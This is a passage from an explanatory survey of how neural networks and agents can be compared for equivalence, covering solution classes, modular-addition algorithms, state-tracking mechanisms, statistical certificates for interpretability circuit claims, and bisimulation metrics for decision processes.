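If we train on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the plain network belongs to all four classes and the mixed network only to the first two, the general and least-squares solutions. These two classes differ when the inputs have a third coordinate that is always 0 in the training data. A general solution may respond to that coordinate in any way, while a least-squares solution ignores it.

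In the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden activations can be rotated or reflected, but this doesn't change how similar they are to one another. In the other two classes, the hidden activations are constrained so little that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that made the activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant, while the network still solved its task of placing the items in a hierarchy.

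This freedom undermines several common ways to compare networks. In one simulation, Braun and colleagues let the weights drift randomly among solutions with the same outputs. RSA scores between least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably. Scores between minimum-norm solutions were stable, but two networks that computed the same function could still get an imperfect score if one minimised its weights and the other its activations. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which class of solution each network belonged to, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

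A decoder trained at the start of such a walk also soon stopped working. In the example, h1 equals x1 in the plain network but 3x1 + 2x2 in the mixed one. A decoder that reads x1 directly from h1 would therefore give 2 on the input (0, 1), where x1 is 0. A newly trained decoder could still recover x1. Recordings from a brain can change over weeks while behaviour stays the same, and Braun and colleagues argue that such drift doesn't have to mean that the brain's function has changed.

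The plain and mixed networks respond identically to noise in their inputs, because they give the same output for every input, but they respond differently to noise in their weights. If every weight has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected squared error, averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), is about 0.0004 for the plain network and 0.003 for the mixed one. The mixed network has larger activations and output weights, which amplify the noise. Braun and colleagues prove that, when the weight noise is suitably scaled between the layers, the solutions with the minimum representation norm are exactly those with the lowest expected error.

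They found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed the networks in ways that preserve every output, such as duplicating units or adding idle ones whose outgoing weights are 0. The changed networks performed as well as the originals on noisy images, but noise in the weights harmed their performance more. An idle unit, for example, starts to affect the output once noise makes its outgoing weights nonzero. Duplicating units led to less harm than the other changes because the duplicates' errors partly average out.

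These results suggest that separately trained networks might end up with similar internals because something in their training favours solutions that tolerate changes to the weights. The theory does not depend on how a network was trained, so we can't use it to work out how often this happens. Nobody has a complete description of the possible solutions for nonlinear networks.

### Adding on a clock face

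Two networks can also use different mechanisms at one level of description and the same mechanism at another. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learn for this task. Both start by placing the two numbers on a circle.

- The clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, which gives 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply them.
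- The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, it lies halfway from the centre towards 7. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies on the rim at 1. Both midpoints are on the line through 1 and 7, as are those of all other pairs that add up to 2. Each possible sum has its own line, like a cut through a pizza.

The pizza algorithm has to treat the two halves of a line alike, which it can do by taking an absolute value. Two ReLU units can compute this, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

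Numbers that lie opposite each other, such as 4 and 10, have the centre as their midpoint. The centre is on every line, so it gives no information about the sum. Opposite pairs don't exist when the modulus is an odd prime such as 59, but some pairs come close. Networks therefore combine several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another.

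*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, argues that the two algorithms are versions of a more abstract one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 34 is determined by its remainders after division by 5 and by 7, so if the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 17. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a network can approximate the method. In a pizza network the paper examines, one group of units repeats its response about every 59/15, or 3.93, numbers. A unit that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The group therefore narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and groups with other spacings narrow it down further. A clock network shows the same pattern.

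An interchange intervention can show what the more abstract description leaves out. Suppose we run each algorithm on 9 + 5, but replace its intermediate result with the one from 1 + 1. In the clock algorithm this changes nothing, since both pairs lead to the point at 2 o'clock. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint moves from inside the circle to the rim on the other side. Both algorithms still answer 2, so a test that checks only the answer can't distinguish them, but one that also compares the intermediate points, or how far the network scores its answer above the others, can.

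Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on which variables we include. They match if we include a variable for the candidates on each circle, although a network that had memorised a table of answers would not match them. If we include the coordinates of the intermediate points, the clock and the pizza differ. The evidence for the shared description comes from the units' response patterns, so it is weaker than evidence from intervening on each group of units would be.

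### Two ways to track a shuffle

Both algorithms for modular addition answer every problem correctly, but in a study of language models that track shuffled objects, the mechanism affected behaviour. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the current order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100.

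"(How) Do Language Models Track State?" describes four algorithms that a transformer might use to track the order of objects as they are rearranged, and reports evidence for two of them. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into one, then repeatedly combines the results in pairs. Each layer can double the number of rearrangements covered, so in the ideal case 100 rearrangements need seven layers. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which for three objects reduces the six possible orders to three. It then combines rearrangements in pairs to find which of the remaining orders is correct.

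To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues used interchange interventions on pairs of sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement. In a chosen layer, they replaced one sequence's activations at the first few positions with those from the other, the source sequence. If the answer changes to that of the source sequence, the information about the first rearrangement was still at those positions. If the information has already moved to later positions, the replacement has no effect.

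In both kinds of model, the number of positions that had to be replaced grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the layer. The models differed when the two final orders had opposite parity, meaning that one takes an odd number of swaps and the other an even number. In the parity-associative models, the final position already had the parity after the early layers, so replacing activations at earlier positions after that could change the rest of the answer but not the parity. In the associative models, the parity moved along with the rest of the information.

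Other measurements supported the same distinction. In the parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, and some attention heads attended mainly to rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. The associative models had no such heads, and a probe could read the parity only from the last layer or not at all. Having several tests agree makes the distinction more convincing, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an algorithm they didn't consider could pass the same tests.

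Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length used in training. Beyond that, the associative models tended to stay accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. When the associative models failed, they began to get the parity and the full order wrong at the same length, whereas the parity-associative models began to get the order wrong while their parity was still right. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained five models on sequences of gradually increasing length. After training on sequences of 25 rearrangements, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two that went on to learn the associative algorithm could already handle 50.

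Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Training models to predict parity first led them to learn the parity-associative algorithm. The researchers classified each model by how its accuracy fell with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, instead of repeating the interventions. The counts therefore assume that this behaviour indicates the mechanism in every model counted.

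### Which differences can show in behaviour

The shuffling models had matched only on sequences of a limited length, so longer sequences could reveal a difference. Similarly, a single network at two points in training may match on some inputs and differ on others. In the ordinary run on division, the transformer had already fitted its training problems but solved almost none of the held-out ones for tens of thousands of steps. During those steps, regular patterns gradually formed in its activations.

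The plain and mixed linear networks give the same output for every input, but further training can make their outputs differ. Suppose we want to change the output for (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (2, 0). We take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, and update only the output weights.

| | Plain | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output on (1, 0) after the step | (1.1, 0) | (2, 0) |
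| Output on (0, 1) after the step | (0, 1) | (0.7, 1) |

The mixed network learns the new answer at once but spoils its answer for (0, 1), which we didn't want to change. Its activations for the two inputs are so similar that changing the output weights for one also affects the other. Kumar and colleagues expect similar interference in networks with entangled representations. Their weight sweeps make this plausible for the skull, because most small changes to the trained network's weights damage the whole picture. But a sweep changes one weight at a time, while training adjusts many weights together to reduce errors, so training may avoid some of the damage.

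Some internal differences don't affect the outputs even after further training. Suppose we rotate the plain network's hidden activations by 45 degrees and rotate the output weights to compensate. If both networks then train on the same data by gradient descent, each update to the rotated network is a rotated version of the original's update, so their outputs stay equal after every step. Random noise in the weights also has the same average effect on both networks if it is equally strong in every direction.

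Yet the two networks respond differently when we intervene on a single unit. If we set the first hidden unit to 0 on the input (1, 0), the original outputs (0, 0) and the rotated network outputs (0.5, −0.5). Further training can also make their outputs differ, depending on the training method. Adam, which Sheppard and colleagues used for the butterfly, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the rotated network's outputs can diverge from the original's. If two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units, their outputs stay equal even under Adam.

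## How many interventions a claim about internal structure needs

Interventional equivalence requires two systems to respond alike to every intervention in a stated set. That set is usually too large to test in full, so researchers test a sample. For example, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so for a single pair of prompts an experimenter could swap the outputs of 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) different sets of heads.

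Suppose two networks disagree on 1% of matched interventions. The probability that they agree on all of 300 randomly chosen interventions is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if they agree on all 300, an experimenter can claim, with a 5% risk of error, that the networks agree on more than 99% of interventions. No number of random tests supports the claim that they agree on every intervention, because the disagreements could be too rare for the tests to find.

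### The distance to the nearest mechanism that falsifies a claim

He and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to many claims about the inside of a network, such as "at most three heads carry the answer". The experimenter has a list of possible actions, each specifying what to set and what to record. A certificate is a rule under which the experimenter can stop after any trial and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs.

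The number of trials needed depends on how hard it is to tell the true mechanism from those that would make the claim false. For one action, let P(o) be the probability of outcome o under the true mechanism, and Q(o) its probability under a mechanism that falsifies the claim. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the sum of P(o) × ln(P(o)/Q(o)) over all outcomes. It is the average evidence, in nats, that one trial gives against the false mechanism. The information distance D* is this divergence, averaged over the trials, for the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out when the experimenter divides the trials among the actions as well as possible.

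He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. The rule always asserts the claim under the true mechanism and does so with probability at most α under the false one. For that to be possible, the experiment's full record has to supply at least ln(1/α) nats of evidence, and each trial supplies at most D*. If α is 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so a distance of 0.01 nats requires about 300 interventions. This matches the opening example. If the two networks in fact always agree, each agreement gives ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, of evidence against a 1% rate of disagreement.

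The cost rises steeply as a claim gets closer to being false. Suppose the claim is that a swap changes a network's answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 94%, then D* is

0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102,

and the bound is 293 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, the bound is about 5,230. In general, the cost grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap.

He and colleagues also construct certificates that approach this lower bound as α goes to 0, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism in advance. At an α of 0.05, their certificates for circuits took between 3.5 and 19 times as many interventions as the bound.

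When D* is 0, an experimenter using a certificate will assert the claim with probability at most α, however many trials they run. If α is 0.05, they would do just as well to ignore the data and assert the claim at random in one of every 20 experiments.

### Two systems that match after two steps

Behaviour alone can leave an experimenter in this position, as He and colleagues show with two small systems whose units hold bits and make random errors.

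- In the recurrent network, each of four units reads the other three and computes their parity. The units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time.
- In the feed-forward chain, the first unit is a fair coin, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time.

The experimenter sets the bit in the first unit and reads an output two steps later, from unit 1 of the network or unit 3 of the chain. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 of the network each hold the parity of three of the original bits. Unit 1 then computes the parity of those three results. The set bit enters three times and every other bit enters twice, so the others cancel. The output therefore equals the set bit unless an odd number of the four computations went wrong, so the two match 57.8% of the time. In the chain, they match if both copies are right or both are wrong, which also happens 57.8% of the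 time.

The systems differ in integrated information, written φ, which integrated information theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and next states would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits. The chain has a φ of 0 because its first unit receives no input from the others, so cutting all connections into that unit changes nothing. The claim "φ is above 0" is true only of the recurrent network, but both systems produce the same data in this experiment, so D* is 0.

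The match holds only at this delay. If the experimenter reads the output after one step, from unit 1 of the network and unit 2 of the chain, the probability of a 1 can differ by up to 0.477. After three steps, it can differ by up to 0.074. Recording a single interior unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four reaches the same odds in about four trials. He and colleagues also prove that, for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network has the same input-output probabilities and a φ of 0. This makes precise a construction used in the unfolding argument about consciousness.

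Recording only some of the interior can leave D* at 0 too. In a five-unit parity network with two hidden units, the recordings of the other three depend on the hidden units only through a product of two factors, each equal to twice a unit's reliability minus 1. Factors of 0.4 and 0.8 give the same recordings as factors of 0.5 and 0.64, however long the recordings last, because both products are 0.32, although φ generally differs. An experimenter can distinguish such cases by setting one of the hidden units just once.

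### Networks with equal accuracy and different circuit sizes

He and colleagues apply the same theory to circuits. They perform interchange interventions on a set of components and count how often the network then gives the answer for the source input. The circuit size at a 90% threshold is the size of the smallest set for which this happens more than 90% of the time.

They first trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report the running parity of six-bit sequences, and all 30 were 100% accurate. The networks were small enough to test every set of units in every context, so the circuit sizes are exact. At the 90% threshold, the circuit had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

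They then compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained using the same recipe but different random seeds. The task was again to name the recipient in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The components were attention heads, and the swaps changed their outputs only at the last token.

| Model | Accuracy | Success rate of the best pair of heads | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Median interventions to certify that the 90% size suffices |
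|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

OpenAI's model clearly differs from the others, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time. The differences between seeds are smaller. All five have a pair that succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the sizes differ only at the stricter threshold. During the second half of one model's training, the size at 95% went from two to three and back, while the best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.3%. So a difference of one head can reflect a small change near the threshold rather than a new mechanism.

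The last column shows that the reported size is a poor guide to how many interventions are needed to establish it. Seeds 49 and 81 both have a size of two at the 90% threshold, but certifying this took over 100 times as many interventions for seed 49. The best pair for seed 49 exceeds the threshold by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for seed 81.

Researchers usually estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and report whichever set clears the threshold. When there are many candidate sets, one of them is likely to do better on the batch than it does in general. He et al. tested this with claims that were false by half a percentage point. The usual method accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. He et al.'s certificates accepted none in 3,600 trials with false claims.

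### Showing that a small circuit works, or that no smaller one does

The statement "the circuit size is three" combines two claims: some set of three heads is enough, and no smaller set is.

One example establishes the first claim, so its information distance depends only on the best candidate. The experimenter must allow for the chance that a bad candidate passes by luck, but the extra evidence this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. He and colleagues reduce it further by giving the most weight to the candidates that a search proposes first and counting only evidence gathered after each proposal. If the first candidate works, the extra evidence required is ln 2, or 0.7 nats. Equally weighting the roughly 10^26 possible sets in the largest model would have added about 60 nats.

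Showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set, and the interventions needed for each one add up. The language model Qwen2.5 0.5B has 336 attention heads, which form 56,280 pairs. For the model's recall of capital cities, He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to certify that three heads suffice at the 90% threshold, 800 to certify that no single head does, and 114,148 to certify that no pair does.

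That is only about two interventions per pair, because most pairs have almost no effect on the answer and two failures are enough to rule a pair out. A pair that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Testing thousands of pairs doesn't require stricter evidence for each one. If the claim is false, some particular pair works at least 90% of the time, and the experimenter can reach the wrong conclusion only by ruling out that pair. Limiting the risk of that mistake to 5% therefore limits the risk for the whole claim to 5%.

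### Predicting the cost before the experiment

In a further study, He and colleagues audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. They studied 16 combinations of model and task, where the tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before running the main tests, they wrote down their claims, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. Each test used a newly drawn pair of prompts and a real intervention.

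They certified 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most k heads suffice", using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted. An uncertified claim may still be true, since the evidence may have been insufficient. Some of the 220 certified claims may also be false. Each certificate allows a 5% risk of error, so about 11 mistakes in 223 audits would be compatible with the guarantee. But every certified set of heads also passed a check on a fresh sample of prompts, which makes many mistakes unlikely.

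The researchers also certified all 118 claims that no smaller set suffices. In six combinations, this established the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold. Recalling capitals takes two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions, although all three are at least 99.9% accurate.

These sizes describe where a swap can switch the answer at the last token. The rest of the network still processes the earlier tokens and turns the heads' outputs into a word, so two certified heads don't fully explain how the model recalls a capital. Circuits of the same size in two models could also run different algorithms.

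### Eliminating rival models

Another approach starts with a list of candidate causal models and eliminates those that give wrong predictions. The first section gave Khanzadeh and colleagues' lower bound on the error of any method that only observes. The bound holds because such a method has the same information whichever of two observationally equivalent candidates is true, so its prediction can match at most one of them on any intervention where they disagree. Eliminating either candidate therefore requires an intervention.

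Their algorithm, Interventional Separation Selection, gives each intervention a cost and considers only those up to a chosen limit:

1. Start with every candidate that fits the observations.
2. Find an intervention within the limit on which two remaining candidates disagree. By default, choose the cheapest.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates any of the remaining candidates.

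Suppose a system computes the parity of three bits, and the candidates are the parity systems A, B and C from the first section. We can see only the output, and we may set h to 0 or 1 on any of the eight inputs, which gives 16 possible interventions. We first set h to 0 on the input (1, 0, 0). A would output 0, while B and C would output 1. If the output is 0, only A remains. If it is 1, we set h to 1 on the same input, where B would output 0 and C would output 1. One or two tests are therefore enough to determine the results of all 16.

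The algorithm never discards a correct candidate, because a correct candidate never makes a wrong prediction. When the algorithm stops, all the remaining candidates agree with the correct one on every permitted intervention, including those that nobody ran. With exact measurements, this conclusion carries no statistical risk, but it requires the correct model to be on the original list.

The algorithm would fail, for example, if the real system worked like A but ignored h on the input (1, 1, 1). The first test would still leave only A, so the algorithm would stop, even though A wrongly predicts that setting h to 1 on (1, 1, 1) will change the output. The algorithm would miss this mistake because it tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree.

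### The coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on images of three coloured digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, larger digits were closer to red and smaller ones closer to green. On these images, ordinary classifiers disagreed with the shape-based labels for 26% of single-digit edits. When one digit in ten had a random hue, so that the training data contained mismatches between colour and digit, this error fell to 3% as the amount of data grew.

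For the main audit, the researchers built networks that process each digit separately and store the result in a single unit. The candidate models differed in how this unit depends on the digit's size and hue. There were infinitely many candidates, so the researchers used an exact optimisation method to decide whether any two remaining ones disagreed by more than 0.05 in output probability.

In the 15 networks whose structure matched the candidates' general form, the algorithm needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, which changed hues or, if the cost limit allowed it, swapped digits. Random testing with the same stopping rule had a total cost more than eight times as high. The list of candidates included a correct one for 96% of the images, and every certificate for these images held on every permitted intervention. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

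The researchers built three more networks that violate the method's main assumption. In these, a separate pathway read the pointer, so the unit that every candidate treated as the pointer's value had no effect on the output, like h in System C. When the researchers edited only the images, the certificates were still correct. But when they could also set this unit, and the cost limit was 1, 97% of runs ended with a wrong certificate. Every candidate gave the unit the same role, so testing it would not have helped the algorithm choose between them.

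Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these wrong certificates. According to Khanzadeh and colleagues, it takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to have a probability of 1 − β of detecting an error that affects a share ρ of interventions. For the modified version of A, which is wrong on one intervention in 16, a 95% chance of detection takes about 48 checks. If the error affects 1% of interventions, it takes about 300, as in the opening example.

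Even with such checks, the method is hard to extend to ordinary networks. Here each relevant quantity had its own unit by design. In a network that spreads quantities over many units, researchers would first have to find an alignment map, and they would have a lot of freedom in choosing it.

### Scores that remain valid when researchers stop early

Many experiments don't list rival mechanisms. Researchers run interventions, watch an average such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and stop when the result looks convincing. This makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval unreliable, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every test. The probability that all the intervals contain the true average is at least 95%.

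The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible sample sizes. It assigns a risk of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) to the interval after n tests, and these risks add up to 5% over all n. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after 1,000 tests extends 9.5 percentage points on either side of the average. It would extend only 4.3 points if the experimenter had decided in advance to run 1,000 tests and look once.

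Asiaee's other version usually gives a much narrower interval. For each possible average m, we imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether each score will be above or below m, at odds that are fair if m is correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval includes only the values of m for which the gambler hasn't reached 20 dollars. When the scores barely vary, the gambler's money grows quickly for wrong values of m, so the interval soon shrinks. In Asiaee's experiments, this version typically needed between a tenth and a thirtieth as many tests.

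One experiment compared a digit classifier with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on 99.0% of tests. Certifying at least 90% agreement took 64 tests with the gambling method and 1,141 with the simpler one. But when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same networks agreed on only 68.9% of tests. A certified score therefore has little meaning unless the researchers also report how they chose the interventions.

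The choice of score also matters. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee certified that restoring the outputs of three heads recovers, on average, at least 95% of the model's preference for the correct name. He and colleagues found a different set of three heads, and swapping them switched the model's answer 90.5% of the time. The results don't conflict, because the first score measures the size of the preference and the second measures how often the answer changes.

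The method also lets researchers direct their tests towards likely failures. If they test an intervention twice as often as planned, each result counts half as much, so the average still reflects the original plan. They also draw a fixed share of tests from that plan to keep any single result from counting too heavily. Directed testing was no faster than random testing in Asiaee's comparisons, which had five runs per method. Random testing took a median of 88 tests to show that one smaller network was a poor match, while a directed method that learned from earlier failures took 118. To certify a good match, random testing took a median of 1,217 tests and the directed method took 3,800.

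An interval can be valid and still mislead if it is for the wrong score. In an earlier example, System C had an IIA of 100% with a model whose internal variable did not correspond to C's. Asiaee's method would correctly certify a high IIA there without revealing the mismatch. Asiaee acknowledges this limit and describes the method as a way to estimate a chosen quantity, not to decide whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

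### Comparing the three guarantees

| | He and colleagues | Khanzadeh and colleagues | Asiaee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified claim | A structural quantity, such as circuit size, is above or below a limit | The remaining models predict the result of every permitted intervention | An average intervention score is above or below a limit |
| Risk of a false certificate | At most α | None with exact measurements, if a correct model is on the list | At most a chosen level, such as 5% |
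| Choice that researchers must justify | The components, prompts and threshold | The list of candidate models | The score and how often each intervention occurs |

Only the method of Khanzadeh and colleagues can reach a conclusion about every permitted intervention without running them all, and it does so by assuming much more about the system than the other methods do. The method of Asiaee and colleagues is the easiest to apply to two trained networks, because the score can be whether the networks agree after a matched intervention. It is also the most useful for planning, since a pilot can show whether a claim will take hundreds of interventions or hundreds of thousands.

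The guarantees are theorems, so other researchers can check the proofs. The experimental results come from the teams that devised the methods and need independent replication. Replication matters most for the predicted number of interventions in the language-model audits, each of which ran only once, and for the 69% detection rate, which comes from three networks built to make the method fail. It would also be useful to know whether Asiaee's gambling method reduces the number of interventions needed for larger models, since the experiments used a small digit classifier and GPT-2 small.

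All three methods take the map between variables as given. The parity layer with units a, b and c had an IIA of 100% for B's algorithm under one map and for A's under another. About 300 successful swaps under each map would certify an IIA above 99% for both algorithms, and further swaps would not help us choose between them.

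## When two agents count as the same

An agent's actions affect what it observes next. For example, an agent that turns left sees whatever is on the left. A network that classifies photographs has no such influence on which photograph it receives next. Two agents with different rules may therefore never reach a situation where they would act differently. People also describe agents by their goals and beliefs, so "the same agent" could mean the same actions, goal, beliefs or mechanism.

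Suppose two agents repeatedly run through a T-shaped maze. On each trial, each agent chooses the left or right arm, one of which contains food.

- The rule agent stores the direction "left" and follows it on every trial.
- The predicting agent stores a prediction of where the food is, at first "left", and goes there. If it finds the arm empty, it changes its prediction to the other arm.

| What the experimenter does | Rule agent's choices | Predicting agent's choices |
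|---|---|---|
| Leaves the food on the left | left, left, left | left, left, left |
| Moves the food to the right before trial 2 | left, left, left | left, left, right |
| Overwrites the stored direction with "right" before trial 2, and leaves the food on the left | left, right, right | left, right, left |

Moving the food, an external change, makes the agents behave differently only on trial 3, because the predicting agent first has to find an empty arm. Overwriting the stored direction, an internal intervention, also takes until trial 3 to reveal a difference. Both agents turn right on trial 2, so an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the two stored directions play the same role. On trial 3, the predicting agent corrects its mistake, while the rule agent repeats it.

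### Histories that occur and histories that could occur

A history is the sequence of actions and observations up to some point, and a policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Saying that two policies agree can mean that they give the same probabilities after every history, or only after those that occur in a particular environment.

Two agents that agree in the weaker sense produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Both start with the same empty history. If they act with the same probabilities after it, the environment gives them the same observations with the same probabilities, so the same histories can occur at the next step, and so on. As long as the food stays on the left, watching the two maze agents for longer will never distinguish them. Each trial adds one of two choices and one of two observations, so there are 4^10, or 1,048,576,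 conceivable histories after ten trials, but only one of them occurs.

Some histories occur only if someone interferes, whatever the environment. For example, a variant of the rule agent might go left until it has been in the right arm once, and always go right after that. It never enters the right arm on its own, so it behaves just like the ordinary rule agent wherever the food is placed. An experimenter could tell them apart by pushing both into the right arm once and seeing what they do next.

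### Changing the environment and changing the agent

Moving the food changes what an agent observes but not its policy, so anyone who knows the policy for every history can work out what the agent will do in any maze. Overwriting a stored prediction changes how the agent responds to the same history. The policy doesn't determine this new response, because it doesn't specify what the agent would do if it had always found food on the left but predicted food on the right.

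Two agents with the same policy on all histories behave alike in every environment, and only an intervention on the agents themselves could tell them apart. In the first section's example of such a pair, one agent stores a running count of its errors and the other recounts them from a log.

In the maze, a switching agent remembers its last choice and whether that choice led to food. It repeats the choice if it found food and switches if it didn't, and it starts as if it had just found food on the left. This description doesn't include a prediction, but the switching agent makes the same choices as the predicting agent wherever the food is. We can also match their internal states by translating "last went left, found food" and "last went right, found nothing" into "predicts left", and the other two memories into "predicts right". Under this translation, the two agents respond alike to interventions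 as long as we always overwrite the choice and the result together. It is then hard to say what the predicting agent has that the switching agent lacks, apart from the name of a variable.

The boundary between agent and environment is also partly a choice. For example, the predicting agent might write its prediction on a notepad and read it back before each trial. Editing the notepad is then an intervention on the agent if we count the notepad as part of its memory, and an intervention on the environment if we count it as outside the agent.

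### Measuring how alike two situations are

Bisimulation is a relation in which each of two systems can match every move of the other. Research on decision-making uses a version of it for Markov decision processes, the standard model of the problem an agent faces. A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it specifies a reward and the probability of each next state. The value of a state is the expected total reward from there under the best policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1.

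*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapted an algorithm for shrinking automata to these processes. The definition now in use comes from *Equivalence notions and model minimization in Markov decision processes* (Givan, Dean and Greig, 2003). It adds a condition on rewards to Larsen and Skou's probabilistic bisimulation. For every action, two states in the same class must have the same immediate reward and the same probability of leading into each class. Partition refinement finds these classes too.

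The definition requires exact equality, which is a problem when the probabilities are estimates. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c_R × |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T × K_d(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

Here r is the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state. K_d is the distance between two distributions. To compute it, we consider every way of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between states, multiply each amount moved by the distance d it moves, and take the smallest possible total. The weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1, and a natural choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, we solve it by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the formula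 repeatedly. In the limit, the distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

We can see how this works with two states, one action and γ = 0.9. State u gives reward 0 forever and state v gives reward 1 forever. The formula becomes

d(u, v) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d(u, v),

and the repeated calculation gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, up to the solution of 1. Now add two states with reward 0. State s leads to u or v with probability 0.5 each, and state t leads to u with probability 0.51 and to v with probability 0.49. They are not bisimilar. But turning one distribution into the other means moving only 0.01 of probability over a distance of 1, so d(s, t) is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

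Ferns and colleagues prove that c_R times the difference between two states' values is never larger than the distance between the states, provided that c_T is at least γ. In the example, v has value 10, s has value 4.5 and t has value 4.41. The values of s and t differ by 0.09. Multiplying that by c_R, which is 0.1, gives 0.009, exactly the distance between them. The bound is much looser when nearby states are merged. If every merged state lies within ε of a representative, the values can be wrong by up to 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, that allows an error of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

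These distances compare the situations an agent can face, not the agents themselves. The rule agent and the predicting agent stand at the same junction in the same maze, so the distance between their situations is 0 whatever they do next. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, compare whole decision problems instead of single states, but they don't compare agents either. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two decision problems are equivalent, and they prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent process is NP-hard.

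Later metrics partly take the agent into account. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) reviews several that drop the weight c_R and differ in how they treat actions. Suppose one junction has food on the left and another has food on the right. Food gives a reward of 1, and the run ends after one choice.

| Metric | What it compares | Distance between the junctions |
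|---|---|---|
| Original | The same action in both states | 1 |
| Lax | Each action with its best match in the other state | 0 |
| Fixed policy, "always go left" | What this policy obtains in each state | 1 |
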